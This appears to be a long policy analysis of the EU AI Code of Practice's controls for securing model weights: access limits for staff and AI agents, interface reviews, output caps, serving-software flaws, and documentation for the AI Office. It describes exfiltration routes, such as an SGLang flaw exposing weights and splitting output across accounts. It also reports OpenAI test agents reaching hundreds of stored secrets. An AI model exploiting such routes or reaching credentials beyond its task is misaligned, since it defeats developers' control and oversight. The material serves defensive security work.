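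A misused key can go unnoticed for weeks. In a recent case, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but the damage could have been far greater if the stolen key had belonged to a program that reads them.

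### Whether an AI agent is software or staff

AI agents now write much of the code at the leading companies and run many of the experiments. An agent is a program that uses a model to decide its next steps, so under point (1) it is software and needs explicit authorisation. But an agent often runs under the account of the engineer who started it, with all of that engineer's permissions, and the log records its actions under the engineer's name. If one of the 20 people allowed to copy weights starts 30 agents this way, those 30 programs can copy the weights too.

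Point (4) limits the number of "people" with access, but a literal reading that leaves out agents is hard to defend. It would let a company keep to a limit of 20 people while 1,000 agents had the same access. The objective of point (4) is to reduce the risk from insiders, and the Code's glossary counts AI models as insiders. The recitals also call for interpreting the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk. A careful signatory will set a separate ceiling for agents, which can be zero for most kinds of access listed below "fine-tuning through a service" in the table.

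Booth and colleagues leave the choice between the two models open. They ask how a company should handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" a person, how to tie its identity to that person's, and how to grant it the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. In the later post, NIST says more definitely that an agent should have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. The log can then record which agent acted and on which engineer's authority, and the agent can have fewer permissions than the engineer. The agent in the corrupted-answers example could read error logs and request test runs, while only the engineer could open the weights.

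Detailed guidance will take longer. The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and the NIST centre that runs the project is still inviting comments (NCCoE, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). In the meantime, signatories have to choose their own approach.

NIST warns that people who get too many requests to give agents more access start clicking "allow" by reflex, as they do with login prompts. An engineer who supervises 30 agents that each send ten requests a day gets 300 requests, or one every 96 seconds of an eight-hour day. It is more realistic for a person to approve a plan once, with a fixed list of permitted actions, and for the system to block everything else. Opening or copying weights is rare enough for a person to decide each time.

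Agents also make forgotten credentials more dangerous, because they may try many routes to a goal and can use whatever they find. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI found its own test agents had reached hundreds of stored secrets in its systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company has since reduced standing privileges (permissions that stay active even when no one is using them) in its research systems.

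Permission to write code should be granted with the same care. If an agent changes the program that loads the weights, a human reviewer should check the new version before the build system signs it.

### A six-monthly review with numbers

Suppose the developer of the example fleet reviews its permissions on 1 January and 1 July. The January review left only permissions that people needed. In July the list contains 96 people with non-hardened access, and the reviewers compare it with the usage log, the staff directory and answers from each person's manager.

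| What the reviewers find | People | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Used the access recently and still needs it | 52 | Keep it |
| Could do the same work through the fine-tuning service | 14 | Move them to the service |
| Has changed teams or finished the project | 18 | Remove it |
| Has left the company, or the contract has ended | 5 | Remove it and check the log for use after that date |
| Nobody can explain the permission | 7 | Suspend it and investigate |

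At ten minutes a person, the review takes 16 hours and cuts the list almost in half. But 30 of the permissions, those in the last three rows, had been unneeded for some time. One belonged to an engineer who got access on 2 January for a two-week job. The job ended on 16 January, but the permission stayed active for another 166 days, and anyone who hijacked the account in that time could have used it.

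If permissions become unnecessary at a steady rate of five a month and the company checks them every six months, it has about 15 unnecessary permissions on an average day. The next table compares the six-monthly check with other methods at the same rate, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes and that people don't renew permissions they no longer need.

| Method | Longest life of a useless permission | Average life | Useless permissions on an average day |
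|---|---|---|---|
| Review every six months | 184 days | About 3 months | 15 |
| Review every month | 31 days | About 15 days | 2 or 3 |
| Automatic expiry after 14 days | 14 days | 7 days | About 1 |
| Access for eight hours at a time | 8 hours | 4 hours | Almost none |

The more important advantage of automatic expiry is that a permission ends if nobody acts, which helps when people are careless. In a review, a manager with 96 names to check and an "approve all" button will probably approve some that should be removed. If reviewers wrongly keep a quarter of the 30 that should be removed, seven or eight will remain until January, and some will by then have been useless for almost a year.

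Under the 14-day rule, the 52 people who still need access would have to renew it about 1,350 times a year in total, and they may come to do so out of habit. The system can counter this by not renewing unused permissions. Eight-hour access would mean more than 10,000 requests a year, so software would have to grant most of them automatically to people on an approved list. Somebody still has to check that list and who can grant permissions, and six months is a long time between checks of either. Companies' public commitments don't always specify an interval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, commits the company only to "regular review" of access to unreleased weights.

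Access reviews should cover programs as well as people. Programs' permissions tend to last longer because there is no resignation or change of team to prompt their removal. Each program needs a named owner, and when that person leaves, the company should find a new owner or switch the program off.

### Emergency accounts

Companies keep emergency accounts that bypass the usual checks, because engineers may need another way in to repair the login system if it fails. Point (1) makes no exception for these accounts. They often have wide permissions and a password that several people know, so the log can't show who used them. They also tend to be left out of reviews because they belong to nobody in particular.

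An emergency account can still have strong authentication. The company can register two hardware keys for it, lock them in separate safes and alert the whole security team whenever anyone logs in. After each use, staff should replace the credentials and write down what happened. The account doesn't need to open the weights, because it exists to repair the login system, and engineers can then use their normal accounts. RAND's SL5 goes further and rules out alternative ways of accessing the weights, which means a company could lose them in an accident.

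### Tools that need the full weights

Some researchers have a good reason to ask for access to all the weights. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a model, and their tools commonly load all the weights into a program that the researcher controls. Many debugging tools do the same. RAND notes that popular software for both purposes meets none of the restrictions RAND proposes at SL3. If 80 researchers use such tools on the finished model, 80 people have non-hardened access, whatever their job titles.

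Outside testers add to the demand for access. Appendix 3 of the Code requires signatories to give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model's internal values and to the version with the fewest safety measures. It also instructs signatories to weigh the security risk of giving this access. Because internal values are not the weights themselves, a tester can often have them without being able to read the weight file, but the standard tools do not separate the two kinds of access.

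Researchers can develop most methods on a model whose weights are already public and move to the unreleased model only for the final experiments. RAND's isolated network permits any tool for those experiments, but researchers must work in a sealed room that holds few people. A service that runs the analysis beside the weights and returns only the results can support many more researchers, but someone must first make sure that users can't extract the weights through it piece by piece.

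## Reviewing the interfaces to the weights and limiting what they output

Everyone who works with a model, from a customer to an interpretability researcher, reaches its weights through some program, which determines how much of the model they could take away. Points (2) and (3) of Appendix 4.3 therefore call for reviewing these interfaces and hardening them. Both measures are necessary because an insider could still take the weights through a flawless program that returns whatever the user requests, and an outsider could use a flaw in the program to switch off a cap on output.

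### Functions, caps and sealed rooms

RAND's SL3 bars everyone, including authorised users, from reading a copy of the weights directly. Every interface to every copy must follow at least one of three designs, although a security team may reject a design as too weak or add its own.

Under the most restrictive design, users can call only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For a chat service, the function takes text and returns tokens or logits, which are the model's scores for every possible next token. For fine-tuning, RAND proposes a pair of functions. The first takes an input, already converted to numbers, and returns the output of the model's final layer. The researcher's own program calculates how that output should change and sends the corrections, called gradients, to the second function, which passes them back through the model and returns the matching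 corrections for the input. This lets the researcher experiment with training methods while the weights stay on the server. Certified functions suit any task that many people repeat, because one review covers every use.

For experiments that don't fit a fixed list of functions, RAND would let researchers run any code beside the weights, on a server that accepts uploads freely but releases very little data. RAND's example is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, roughly four times as fast as a person reads. This suits work with small results, such as a test score or a short table.

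In an isolated room, people can run arbitrary code and see unlimited output. The computers have no network connection and no working USB or Bluetooth, and guards check that no storage device enters or leaves. The room suits the hardest debugging and research tools that need all the weights at once. RAND assumes that people can take very little out in their heads or on paper. This is reasonable, since a terabyte printed at 3,000 characters a page would fill more than 300 million pages. RAND is less confident that guards can always keep digital devices out. The room also costs more than the other designs and is harder to expand.

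Most developers will need more than one of these designs. Whichever they choose, RAND warns against leaving a separate interface to a highly capable model outside the limits or the monitoring.

### What a reviewer has to rule out

A reviewer of an interface to the weights has to consider what someone could learn by calling a function a million times, as well as running the ordinary test of whether it returns the right answer. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight on request. One call reveals almost nothing, but a user could repeat it until they had all the weights. RAND also warns against letting users run the model with any loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors) they choose. Certifying a function therefore takes much more work than checking that it doesn't copy the weight file.

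A useful review record lists what each function accepts, what it returns, the maximum size of a result and why the result cannot contain weights. Error messages, logs and debugging commands also belong in the record because they are outputs, even if they weren't designed to be.

The review is manageable only if there is little code to read. Under RAND's SL3, the code should offer simple forms of access and use as little outside software as possible, all of it well established. Restricting outside software is sensible, since RAND cites an industry analysis in which 48% of open-source codebases contained at least one known high-risk flaw.

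### Flaws in the software that runs models

Serving software loads the weights onto the GPUs, accepts requests and returns answers, so it is the interface that handles the weights most often. Several popular serving programs are open source, and outsiders found serious flaws in many of them in 2025 and 2026.

The most relevant flaw is in a program called SGLang. If the operator has not set any API keys, a remote attacker can copy out all of the model's weights, according to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. The functions involved send weights from one machine to another, which servers sometimes have good reason to do. CERT/CC lists this flaw among six vulnerabilities in SGLang, most of which an attacker can exploit without logging in. Another reveals the server's API keys if the operator has set only the administrator's key.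 A reviewer who checked which functions can send weights, and who can call them, would have had a good chance of finding the flaw that exposes the weights.

No patch existed when CERT/CC published the advisory, and its attempts to coordinate with the project's maintainers had failed. RAND's SL3 gives companies seven days to install critical updates on production systems, but that rule doesn't help when no update exists. The company then has to switch off the faulty function, block network access to it or write its own fix.

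Functions that a company doesn't use can be just as dangerous as the ones it uses. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) describes a flaw that matters only if the operator has enabled a backup feature. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that llama.cpp, another open-source program, had a critical flaw in an optional component that spreads a model across several machines. Removing optional features is often quicker than reviewing them.

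The same mistake can also appear in many programs. Python's pickle format, which programs use to save and exchange data, can also contain instructions, and a program that loads a pickle from an untrusted source may run them. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* finds unsafe uses of pickle in serving software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft, as well as in SGLang and the widely used vLLM. The flaw spread because developers copied files between projects, sometimes line for line. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) reports that it originated in Meta's framework for its Llama models. A company that writes its own serving software can inherit such a flaw by copying a single file, so reviewers who find an unsafe pattern once should search all the company's code for it.

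Reviewers need to test the finished program with the same settings that the production servers use, because reading the settings or the source code alone can miss flaws like two found in vLLM. Operators can forbid vLLM to run code that comes with a downloaded model, but NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that two of vLLM's files ignored that setting. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* describes a security check in vLLM that stopped working when Python ran in its optimised mode. A reviewer who only read the code could have approved the program without noticing that it skipped the check in that mode.

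Minor leaks deserve more attention than their severity suggests because attackers can combine them with other flaws. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message that contained an address from the server's memory. Operating systems randomize such addresses to make break-ins harder, and the leak cut the possibilities from 4 billion to about 8, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*. Together with a flaw in an image library, the leak could let an attacker run code on the server. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* reports a similar chain of flaws in NVIDIA's serving software that began with a minor information leak and could have let attackers steal models. NVIDIA fixed the main flaw in version 25.07, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities.

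OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama, a program for running models, that could let an outsider obtain parts of the server's memory directly, without logging in. A serving program's memory can hold weights and keys, so a reviewer should treat any leak from it as a possible leak of either.

Developers have fixed most of these flaws. A company that writes all its own serving software avoids them, but that software still has to load files, report errors and pass data between machines. Outside researchers can't examine it, so the company's reviewers may be the only people who look for mistakes before an attacker does.

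### People, automated tools or both

The "and/or" in point (2) lets a signatory choose between a review by its security team and an automated one. Samwald and colleagues set the standard for automated review relative to how the company checks its other sensitive code. A company that scans its payment system with excellent tools must use equally good ones here, but a company with poor tools everywhere could meet the wording with a poor scan. That company would still have to show that the review reduces the risk enough to meet its Security Goal.

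The automated option covers "software interface code", while the security team's review covers the interfaces themselves. A tool that reads only the code may miss flaws like the one in SGLang, which depends on whether the operator has set API keys on the company's servers. Automated tools are better at finding a known pattern, such as unsafe uses of pickle, in millions of lines of code. They can also check every change on the day an engineer or an AI agent makes it. People are better at judging whether a function that works as intended reveals too much. It is hard to see how a company could certify RAND's first design without human reviewers.

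A review covers only the version the reviewers saw. RAND's SL3 therefore requires two people to approve every update to sensitive code, with no way to bypass approval. It also requires frequent checks of the running software against a protected reference copy. SL4 adds a delay, for example 24 hours, between proposing and approving a change. Without the delay, an intruder who had hijacked two employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight, before anyone else saw it.

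RAND also recommends having skilled outsiders attack the system, with access to its design, its code and an ordinary employee's login details. They should pay special attention to the interface to the weights. At SL4, the company also regularly tries to extract its own weights, both automatically and by hand.

### The arithmetic of an output cap

A cap on output doesn't make theft impossible, but it can make it too slow to be worthwhile. The time it takes to copy the model follows from a simple formula:

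years to copy = effective size of the weights ÷ permitted output per year

RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a year. That is 0.35% of a 1-terabyte model, so copying all of it would take about 285 years.

The effective size is the amount of data that would be useful to a thief, which can be much smaller than the file. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits but a 4-bit version would be enough for the thief, the effective size is 250 gigabytes, and the same cap allows 1.4% of it out each year. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be dangerous on their own, which would reduce the effective size again. The table applies the formula to three limits that RAND mentions.

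| What the thief needs from a 1-terabyte file | 400 KB an hour (3.5 GB a year) | 1% of the file a year (10 GB) | 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each (600 GB a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, 1,000 GB | 285 years | 100 years | 20 months |
| A 4-bit version of 16-bit weights, 250 GB | 71 years | 25 years | 5 months |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version, 62.5 GB | 18 years | 6 years | 5 to 6 weeks |

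RAND expects thieves to find further ways to reduce the amount of data they need to steal. It advises companies to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size, and preferably less. The bottom row uses a sixteenth, which is in line with that advice. RAND doubts that as little as 1% of a model's weights would be of much use to anyone, but adds that this could change because the field is young.

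Output caps protect large models far better than small ones. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Extracting it would take about four years under the hourly limit, but the 50 accounts could output that much in nine days. RAND concedes that rate limits may become untenable if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities.

### Why the cap must apply to the total

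The last column of the table shows how much data users can take out when a company limits each user but not all of them together. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher and a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. One researcher can then take out 12 gigabytes a year, more than 1% of a 1-terabyte model. All 50 can take out 600 gigabytes a year, 60 times RAND's example of an aggregate limit of 1%. The 100 people that RAND would allow to use this kind of interface can take out 1.2 terabytes a year, more than the entire model.

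Even if each user's quota is small, an attacker can combine pieces of the model taken through different accounts. A company should therefore set the total first and then divide it among the users. If 50 researchers share 10 gigabytes a year, each gets about 17 megabytes a month. The total has to include output from every capped interface to the model and every server that holds a copy. It also has to carry over from month to month, because if the weights stay valuable for two years, the company needs to limit the output over those two years, which is easy to overlook when quotas reset each month.

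The counter should run on separate equipment, because a researcher who can run any code on the equipment that holds the weights might otherwise interfere with it, deliberately or by accident. RAND's SL4 enforces the limit in hardware, for example by using cables with limited bandwidth. For a 1-terabyte model, its suggested ceiling of 5% of the model's size per year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second.

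### Why a cap cannot protect a chat service

A service with millions of users sends out far more data than its weights contain. At the rate assumed earlier, each of the example fleet's 2,000 servers produces about 3.5 gigabytes of answers a day. The fleet's total is 6.9 terabytes a day, or the size of the model every three and a half hours. A cap on output of 1% of the model's size per year would shut the service down after about two minutes.

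RAND applies its 1% example only to interfaces that run arbitrary code, but the 5% limit at SL4 covers every connection to the outside world. The fleet would reach that limit in about ten minutes. Even if the company counted each server separately, each would reach it in about two weeks. A commercial service of this size could not run under the threshold RAND suggests, though RAND says the threshold needs more research.

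The main protection for a chat service is to let the serving program return only tokens that the model has generated. Reviewers have to confirm that no other function can use the same connection. Confidential computing helps because the key service gives the data key only to an approved version of the program. At SL4, RAND also recommends routing all traffic through special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and handles only simple requests to the model.

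The company can still put a strict cap on all other data leaving the server. Logs, error reports and administrators' sessions need only a tiny fraction of the bandwidth that answers use. If the company sends this traffic over a separate connection, limiting that connection won't affect customers.

Monitoring can reduce part of the remaining risk. RAND's SL3 includes alerts for sudden increases in traffic, unusually long connections and large amounts of output that no human could read. A company can also compare the data leaving each server with the number of tokens it bills customers for. If a server sends out twice as much as customers have paid for, the company should find out why immediately.

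RAND also proposes limiting how fast each account can make requests, and estimates that copying the weights at 100 tokens a second would probably take months. That estimate is conservative, because at 4 bytes a token an account would receive 12.6 gigabytes a year and need about 79 years to receive a terabyte of plain text.

Account limits are also meant to hinder distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate it. Distillation doesn't copy any weights, so point (3), which concerns the exfiltration of "model parameters", arguably does not cover it. RAND's defences include blocking suspicious requests and, at SL4, adding small random changes to the scores the model returns. RAND regards these AI-specific measures as less reliable than most of its other recommendations.

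### What the limits cost researchers

A monthly allowance of 17 megabytes holds nearly three million words of text, but it would run out quickly if used for logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and stores each score in two bytes, the full set of logits for a single token takes up 200 kilobytes. The allowance would run out after 83 tokens, or about 60 words.

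Researchers can often do the analysis on the server and take away only the result. If they keep the 20 highest scores for each token, at about 6 bytes per score, the same allowance covers nearly 140,000 tokens. This approach works when they know in advance what they are looking for. Exploratory research is harder to do this way, because researchers who study a model's internal numbers often want to look at all of them before deciding which matter.

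Researchers could also use up their allowance by accident. A program that prints a 100-byte progress message 100 times a second would use up the month's allowance in less than half an hour. RAND says that companies may need to develop tools that communicate more efficiently and prevent such accidents.

With certified functions, researchers may have to wait for the security team to review a new function before they can test an idea, and the first experiment may then show that the idea doesn't work. In an isolated room, they can start at once if there is a free seat, but they can't look anything up online or work from home.

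Outside evaluators face the same limits with less time to adapt. Under Appendix 3 of the Code, they may receive logits, gradients and activations (the numbers that pass between a model's layers), all of which involve large amounts of data. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, so an evaluator who waits two weeks for a certified function loses half that time. A signatory can avoid the delay by agreeing on the functions before the evaluation starts or by letting evaluators work in the isolated room.

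The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered rate limits an extremely useful protection that barely disturbs legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to that work. The figures above partly support both sides. A cap works well for experiments with small outputs but does not work for a public chat service. For research on a model's internals, it may protect the weights but make the work much slower.

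## Substituting a different control and proving it to the AI Office

Some companies will have good reasons not to use a listed control. For example, a cloud company might not let customers use the TPMs in its rented servers. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory can replace any control marked (a) with another measure that achieves the same objective, without needing the AI Office's permission first. Samwald and colleagues give the company's "organisational context and digital infrastructure" as an example of a reason to do so.

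Each substitute has to achieve the objective of the particular control it replaces. Extra guards at the data centre would not make up for a missing alert on copying, because guards would not stop an engineer from sending the weights to a home computer.

Under Measure 7.3, point (3), the company must use its Model Report to state its Security Goal, describe all its security measures and explain how they meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or with guidance such as RAND's report. For each listed control it replaces, it must justify how the substitute achieves the objective. It doesn't have to show that the listed control was impractical, and a good reason for the substitution doesn't make up for a weak substitute. According to the recitals, a more efficient substitute with equal or better results deserves consideration for wider use.

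The AI Office may learn of a substitute control late. The Model Report is due when the model goes on the market, and the weights may have existed for months by then. Before that, the AI Office sees only the company's general safety and security framework, which describes its measures at a high level. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days after launch. The interim report has to explain why the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to describe the security measures. A poor substitute could therefore be protecting a commercial model for three weeks before the AI Office reads about it.

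### How the list changed between drafts

The right to substitute a different control took shape late in the drafting. The second draft appeared on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The table compares the final text with the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2024) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025).

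| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of security | In line with RAND's SL3 | At least SL3 or equivalent | The company's own Security Goal, which must cover a minimum set of attackers |
| Hostile states | SL4 or above encouraged if the company expects them | At least SL4 or equivalent if the company reasonably foresees attackers of that class | Covered if the company expects them |
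| Status of the listed controls | A minimum list | Illustrative examples | A default list, with justified substitutes |
| Numerical targets | 100% of copies and interfaces protected | None | None |
| Storing weights only on machines reserved for equally sensitive material | Listed | An example | Absent |
| Confidential computing | Once available and practical | If feasible | As appropriate |
| Checking permissions | Regularly | At least every six months | At least every six months |
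| Limiting how many people have non-hardened access | Listed | Absent | Listed |
| Limiting the number of copies | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Neither the drafts nor the final text caps the number of copies, but both drafts name a RAND level as the standard to meet. The drafts also protect "associated assets" such as unpublished research methods, while Appendix 4.2 covers only the weights.

The third draft fixed the level of security and left the choice of controls open. The final text lists controls that a company must use or replace, but lets the company choose its own security goal above the minimum. Under the third draft, a company that reached SL3 could have left out the register of copies without justifying that choice. This freedom was limited, because SL3 includes many protections that the Code has never listed, such as an executive's approval for each full copy.

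The numerical targets in the second draft would have been easy to check. If three of the 2,120 copies in the example fleet had lacked encryption, the company would have scored 99.86% and missed the target. But the score would have been the same whether the three were routine caches or the only copies of a version that never refuses requests.

### Too prescriptive or too hard to judge

In February 2025, Microsoft objected to the second draft's security expectations, including those for stored weights. Its two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, calls them "overly prescriptive" and argues for measures based on risk and outcomes, which would distinguish between more and less dangerous assets and leave the details to technical standards where feasible. The paper is unsigned, but in *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche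 Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), from the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister), Microsoft's German subsidiary lists it among the papers it sent to the German economics ministry on 10 February.

Microsoft had a point about details, since a rule that names one kind of chip can exclude an arrangement that protects keys equally well. But the second draft already cited several of the standards Microsoft recommended, including ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53, so the disagreement was mainly about whether the Code should also have its own list.

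A month later, the third draft turned the list into examples. Its chairs attributed the change to feedback about prescriptiveness but didn't say who had given it. They had received 336 submissions on the second draft, so we can't tell how much Microsoft's objection mattered. The final text partly reversed the change by restoring a default list. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports a finding by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that large technology companies pressed the Commission to weaken the Code and had structural advantages from early in the process. That finding concerns the Code as a whole, so it doesn't explain any particular change to the weight controls.

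The software industry received the final text fairly well. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft among others, welcomed the Code's "additional flexibility", according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The German digital association Bitkom (2025) found the Code simpler than the early drafts but complained that its assessment duties were extensive and vaguely worded.

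Flexibility also makes compliance harder to judge. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Their results are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and formats.

The same problem is probably worse for the security of weights. A test of a model's knowledge of biology at least produces a score, but a company that has prevented every theft looks the same from outside as one that has failed to notice any. If one signatory reported how many unlisted copies it found, another how many alerts it handled, and a third only that an auditor was satisfied, the AI Office could not rank them. The public knows even less, because companies may leave details out of the public summary if publishing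 them would weaken security.

Official guidance could narrow these differences without restoring a fixed list. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets Commitment 8, which concerns who in a company is responsible for managing risk. It examines the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist.

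The same method would suit Commitment 6. Read literally, the encryption control requires a TPM, but its purpose is to keep the key away from anyone who steals the encrypted weights. A checklist based on that purpose could state what evidence a company needs if it keeps its keys outside a TPM.

### A justification for replacing the TPMs

Suppose the developer of the example fleet rents its 2,000 servers from a cloud company that gives customers no access to the TPMs. The developer keeps its wrapping keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant computers used by a central key service. Each server stores an encrypted copy of the finished model and a wrapped data key on its disk, and needs the key service to unwrap that key every time it starts.

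The objective in point (3) of Appendix 4.2 is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights in transit and in storage. The developer still encrypts the weights with AES-256 and differs from the listed control only in where it stores the keys. Its justification should therefore focus on who could obtain a key, and the table shows how it might do that.

| Threat | Protection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
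| A burglar takes a drive or a whole server | The disk holds no usable key, and the key service refuses servers that have gone missing | Testers take a drive and a server off-site and recover no weights |
| An eavesdropper records the traffic | Every connection uses AES-256 and a key exchange of equal strength | A scan of all 2,000 servers finds none that accepts weaker settings |
| An impostor asks for the data key | Servers run in confidential mode, and the key service accepts only processors on the company's list | The service refuses a test machine with a genuine processor that is not on the list |
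| A dishonest administrator exports a wrapping key | The modules never release one unencrypted, and any change to their rules needs two people | One administrator tries to change a rule alone and fails |
| An AI agent uses an engineer's account | The service gives keys only to approved programs, never to people's accounts | A test agent with an engineer's permissions asks for a key and gets none |

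The impostor is the most important threat in the table. Without a TPM, the simplest way for a server to identify itself is with a password or certificate stored in a file on its disk. Anyone who stole the disk would have the encrypted weights, the wrapped key and, if they could reach the key service, the means to unwrap it. The developer avoids this by using the processor's signed proof of identity, so its substitute for one listed control depends on another, confidential computing. If the developer later switched confidential mode off to save money, the justification would no longer hold.

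The logs can provide continuing evidence. If each server starts once a month, there are 24,000 server starts a year across the fleet, and the key service should release 24,000 data keys. If its log shows 24,003 releases, the developer has three to investigate.

The developer can also cite the advantages of a central key service, such as being able to cut off a stolen server. RAND recommends a key management system, and citing that recommendation covers part of the comparison with outside guidance.

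The Model Report should also describe the remaining weaknesses. An attacker who took over the key service could open all 40 checkpoints. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the wrapping keys for the 39 older checkpoints in a separate module that is switched off most of the time. Somebody with physical access to a listed server might forge the server's proof of identity, so the substitute control also depends on good locks and inspections.

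These precautions make the justification convincing. Without the tests, the justification would only describe a design, and the AI Office would have to trust that the developer had built it properly.

### One record for each control

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their measures and key decisions so that they can show the AI Office, on request, that they follow the Code. They don't have to collect this material in one place beforehand. They must also keep certain documents for ten years after launch, but the list covers safety measures, such as training a model to refuse requests, and omits security measures. Keeping security records for as long would be sensible, since a theft may be discovered years later.

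A written policy shows only what a company intended. The table suggests one record for each control that would show whether it works.

| Control | Record | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (1) Register of copies | The latest comparison of the register with a scan of all storage, entry by entry | Unlisted or missing copies that nobody can explain |
| 4.2 (2) Unmanaged devices | The log of a surprise test in which staff try to copy a dummy weight file to an unenrolled laptop | The copy succeeds, or no alert reaches the security team |
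| 4.2 (3) Encryption | An automatic check of every stored copy, its cipher and the location of its wrapping key | A readable copy, or a key stored beside the weights it opens |
| 4.2 (4) Decryption only into memory | A search of the disks after a forced crash with a dummy model | Traces of the dummy model on a disk |
| 4.2 (5) Confidential computing | A log that matches every release of a data key with a successful attestation | A release without an attestation |
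| 4.2 (6) Physical access | A report on how long inspectors took to find a harmless device that testers had hidden | The inspectors never find it |
| 4.3 (1) Authorisation | The latest six-monthly review, with the last use of each permission it removed | Somebody used a permission after leaving the company |
| 4.3 (2) Interface review | The reviewers' findings and the fingerprint of the version they checked | The program now running has a different fingerprint |
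| 4.3 (3) Hardened interfaces | The results of an attempt to extract a dummy model through the interface | The testers get out more data than the limits should allow |
| 4.3 (4) Number of people | A daily count of everyone who has non-hardened access or can request it | The count exceeds the company's limit |

If a company's scans have never found an unlisted copy, or its reviews have never removed a permission, the checks are probably too weak. A record of problems found and fixed is more convincing than one with no problems.

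Small samples can also miss failures. Suppose 21 of the 2,120 copies in the example fleet, about 1%, lack encryption. If staff check 20 copies at random, they have only an 18% chance of picking at least one unencrypted copy. They would have to check about 280 for a 95% chance. Software can check all 2,120, which leaves people free for tests that need them, such as hiding devices in a data centre.

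Independent security reviews can support a signatory's own records. The Model Report must include any available reports from these reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Appendix 4.5 requires the reviews only if the signatory lacks the expertise to check its own security, so a signatory with a large security team may have no reports to include.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand to evaluate a model or restrict its sale in the EU. Stan quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at Sidley Austin, as saying that refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers is enough for a fine. A company that describes a control it has never put in place therefore takes a legal risk even if nobody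 steals the weights.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include cybersecurity. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The AI Office now expects providers to have their documents ready and either to have signed the Code or to comply in another way. It has also opened a whistleblower channel, where an employee could report that a documented control is not in use.

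Model theft was a main concern from the start. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how companies protect physical infrastructure and what access they give outside evaluators. Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the requests but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them for months.

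Companies have to answer formal requests. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to reply, Euractiv reports. A signatory that has kept the ten records up to date can answer quickly, rather than having to reconstruct them after a request arrives and possibly finding gaps.

### Five days to report a theft

A signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware that the weights have been stolen. The deadline also applies if the signatory suspects a theft with reasonable likelihood. The Code specifies "business days" for several other deadlines but not for this one, so weekends presumably count.

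The wording covers breaches that a model's "involvement" led to, which is slightly awkward because stolen weights are the target of a theft rather than its cause. The glossary removes most of the doubt by defining exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. An intruder who opens the weight file without copying it therefore triggers the deadline too.

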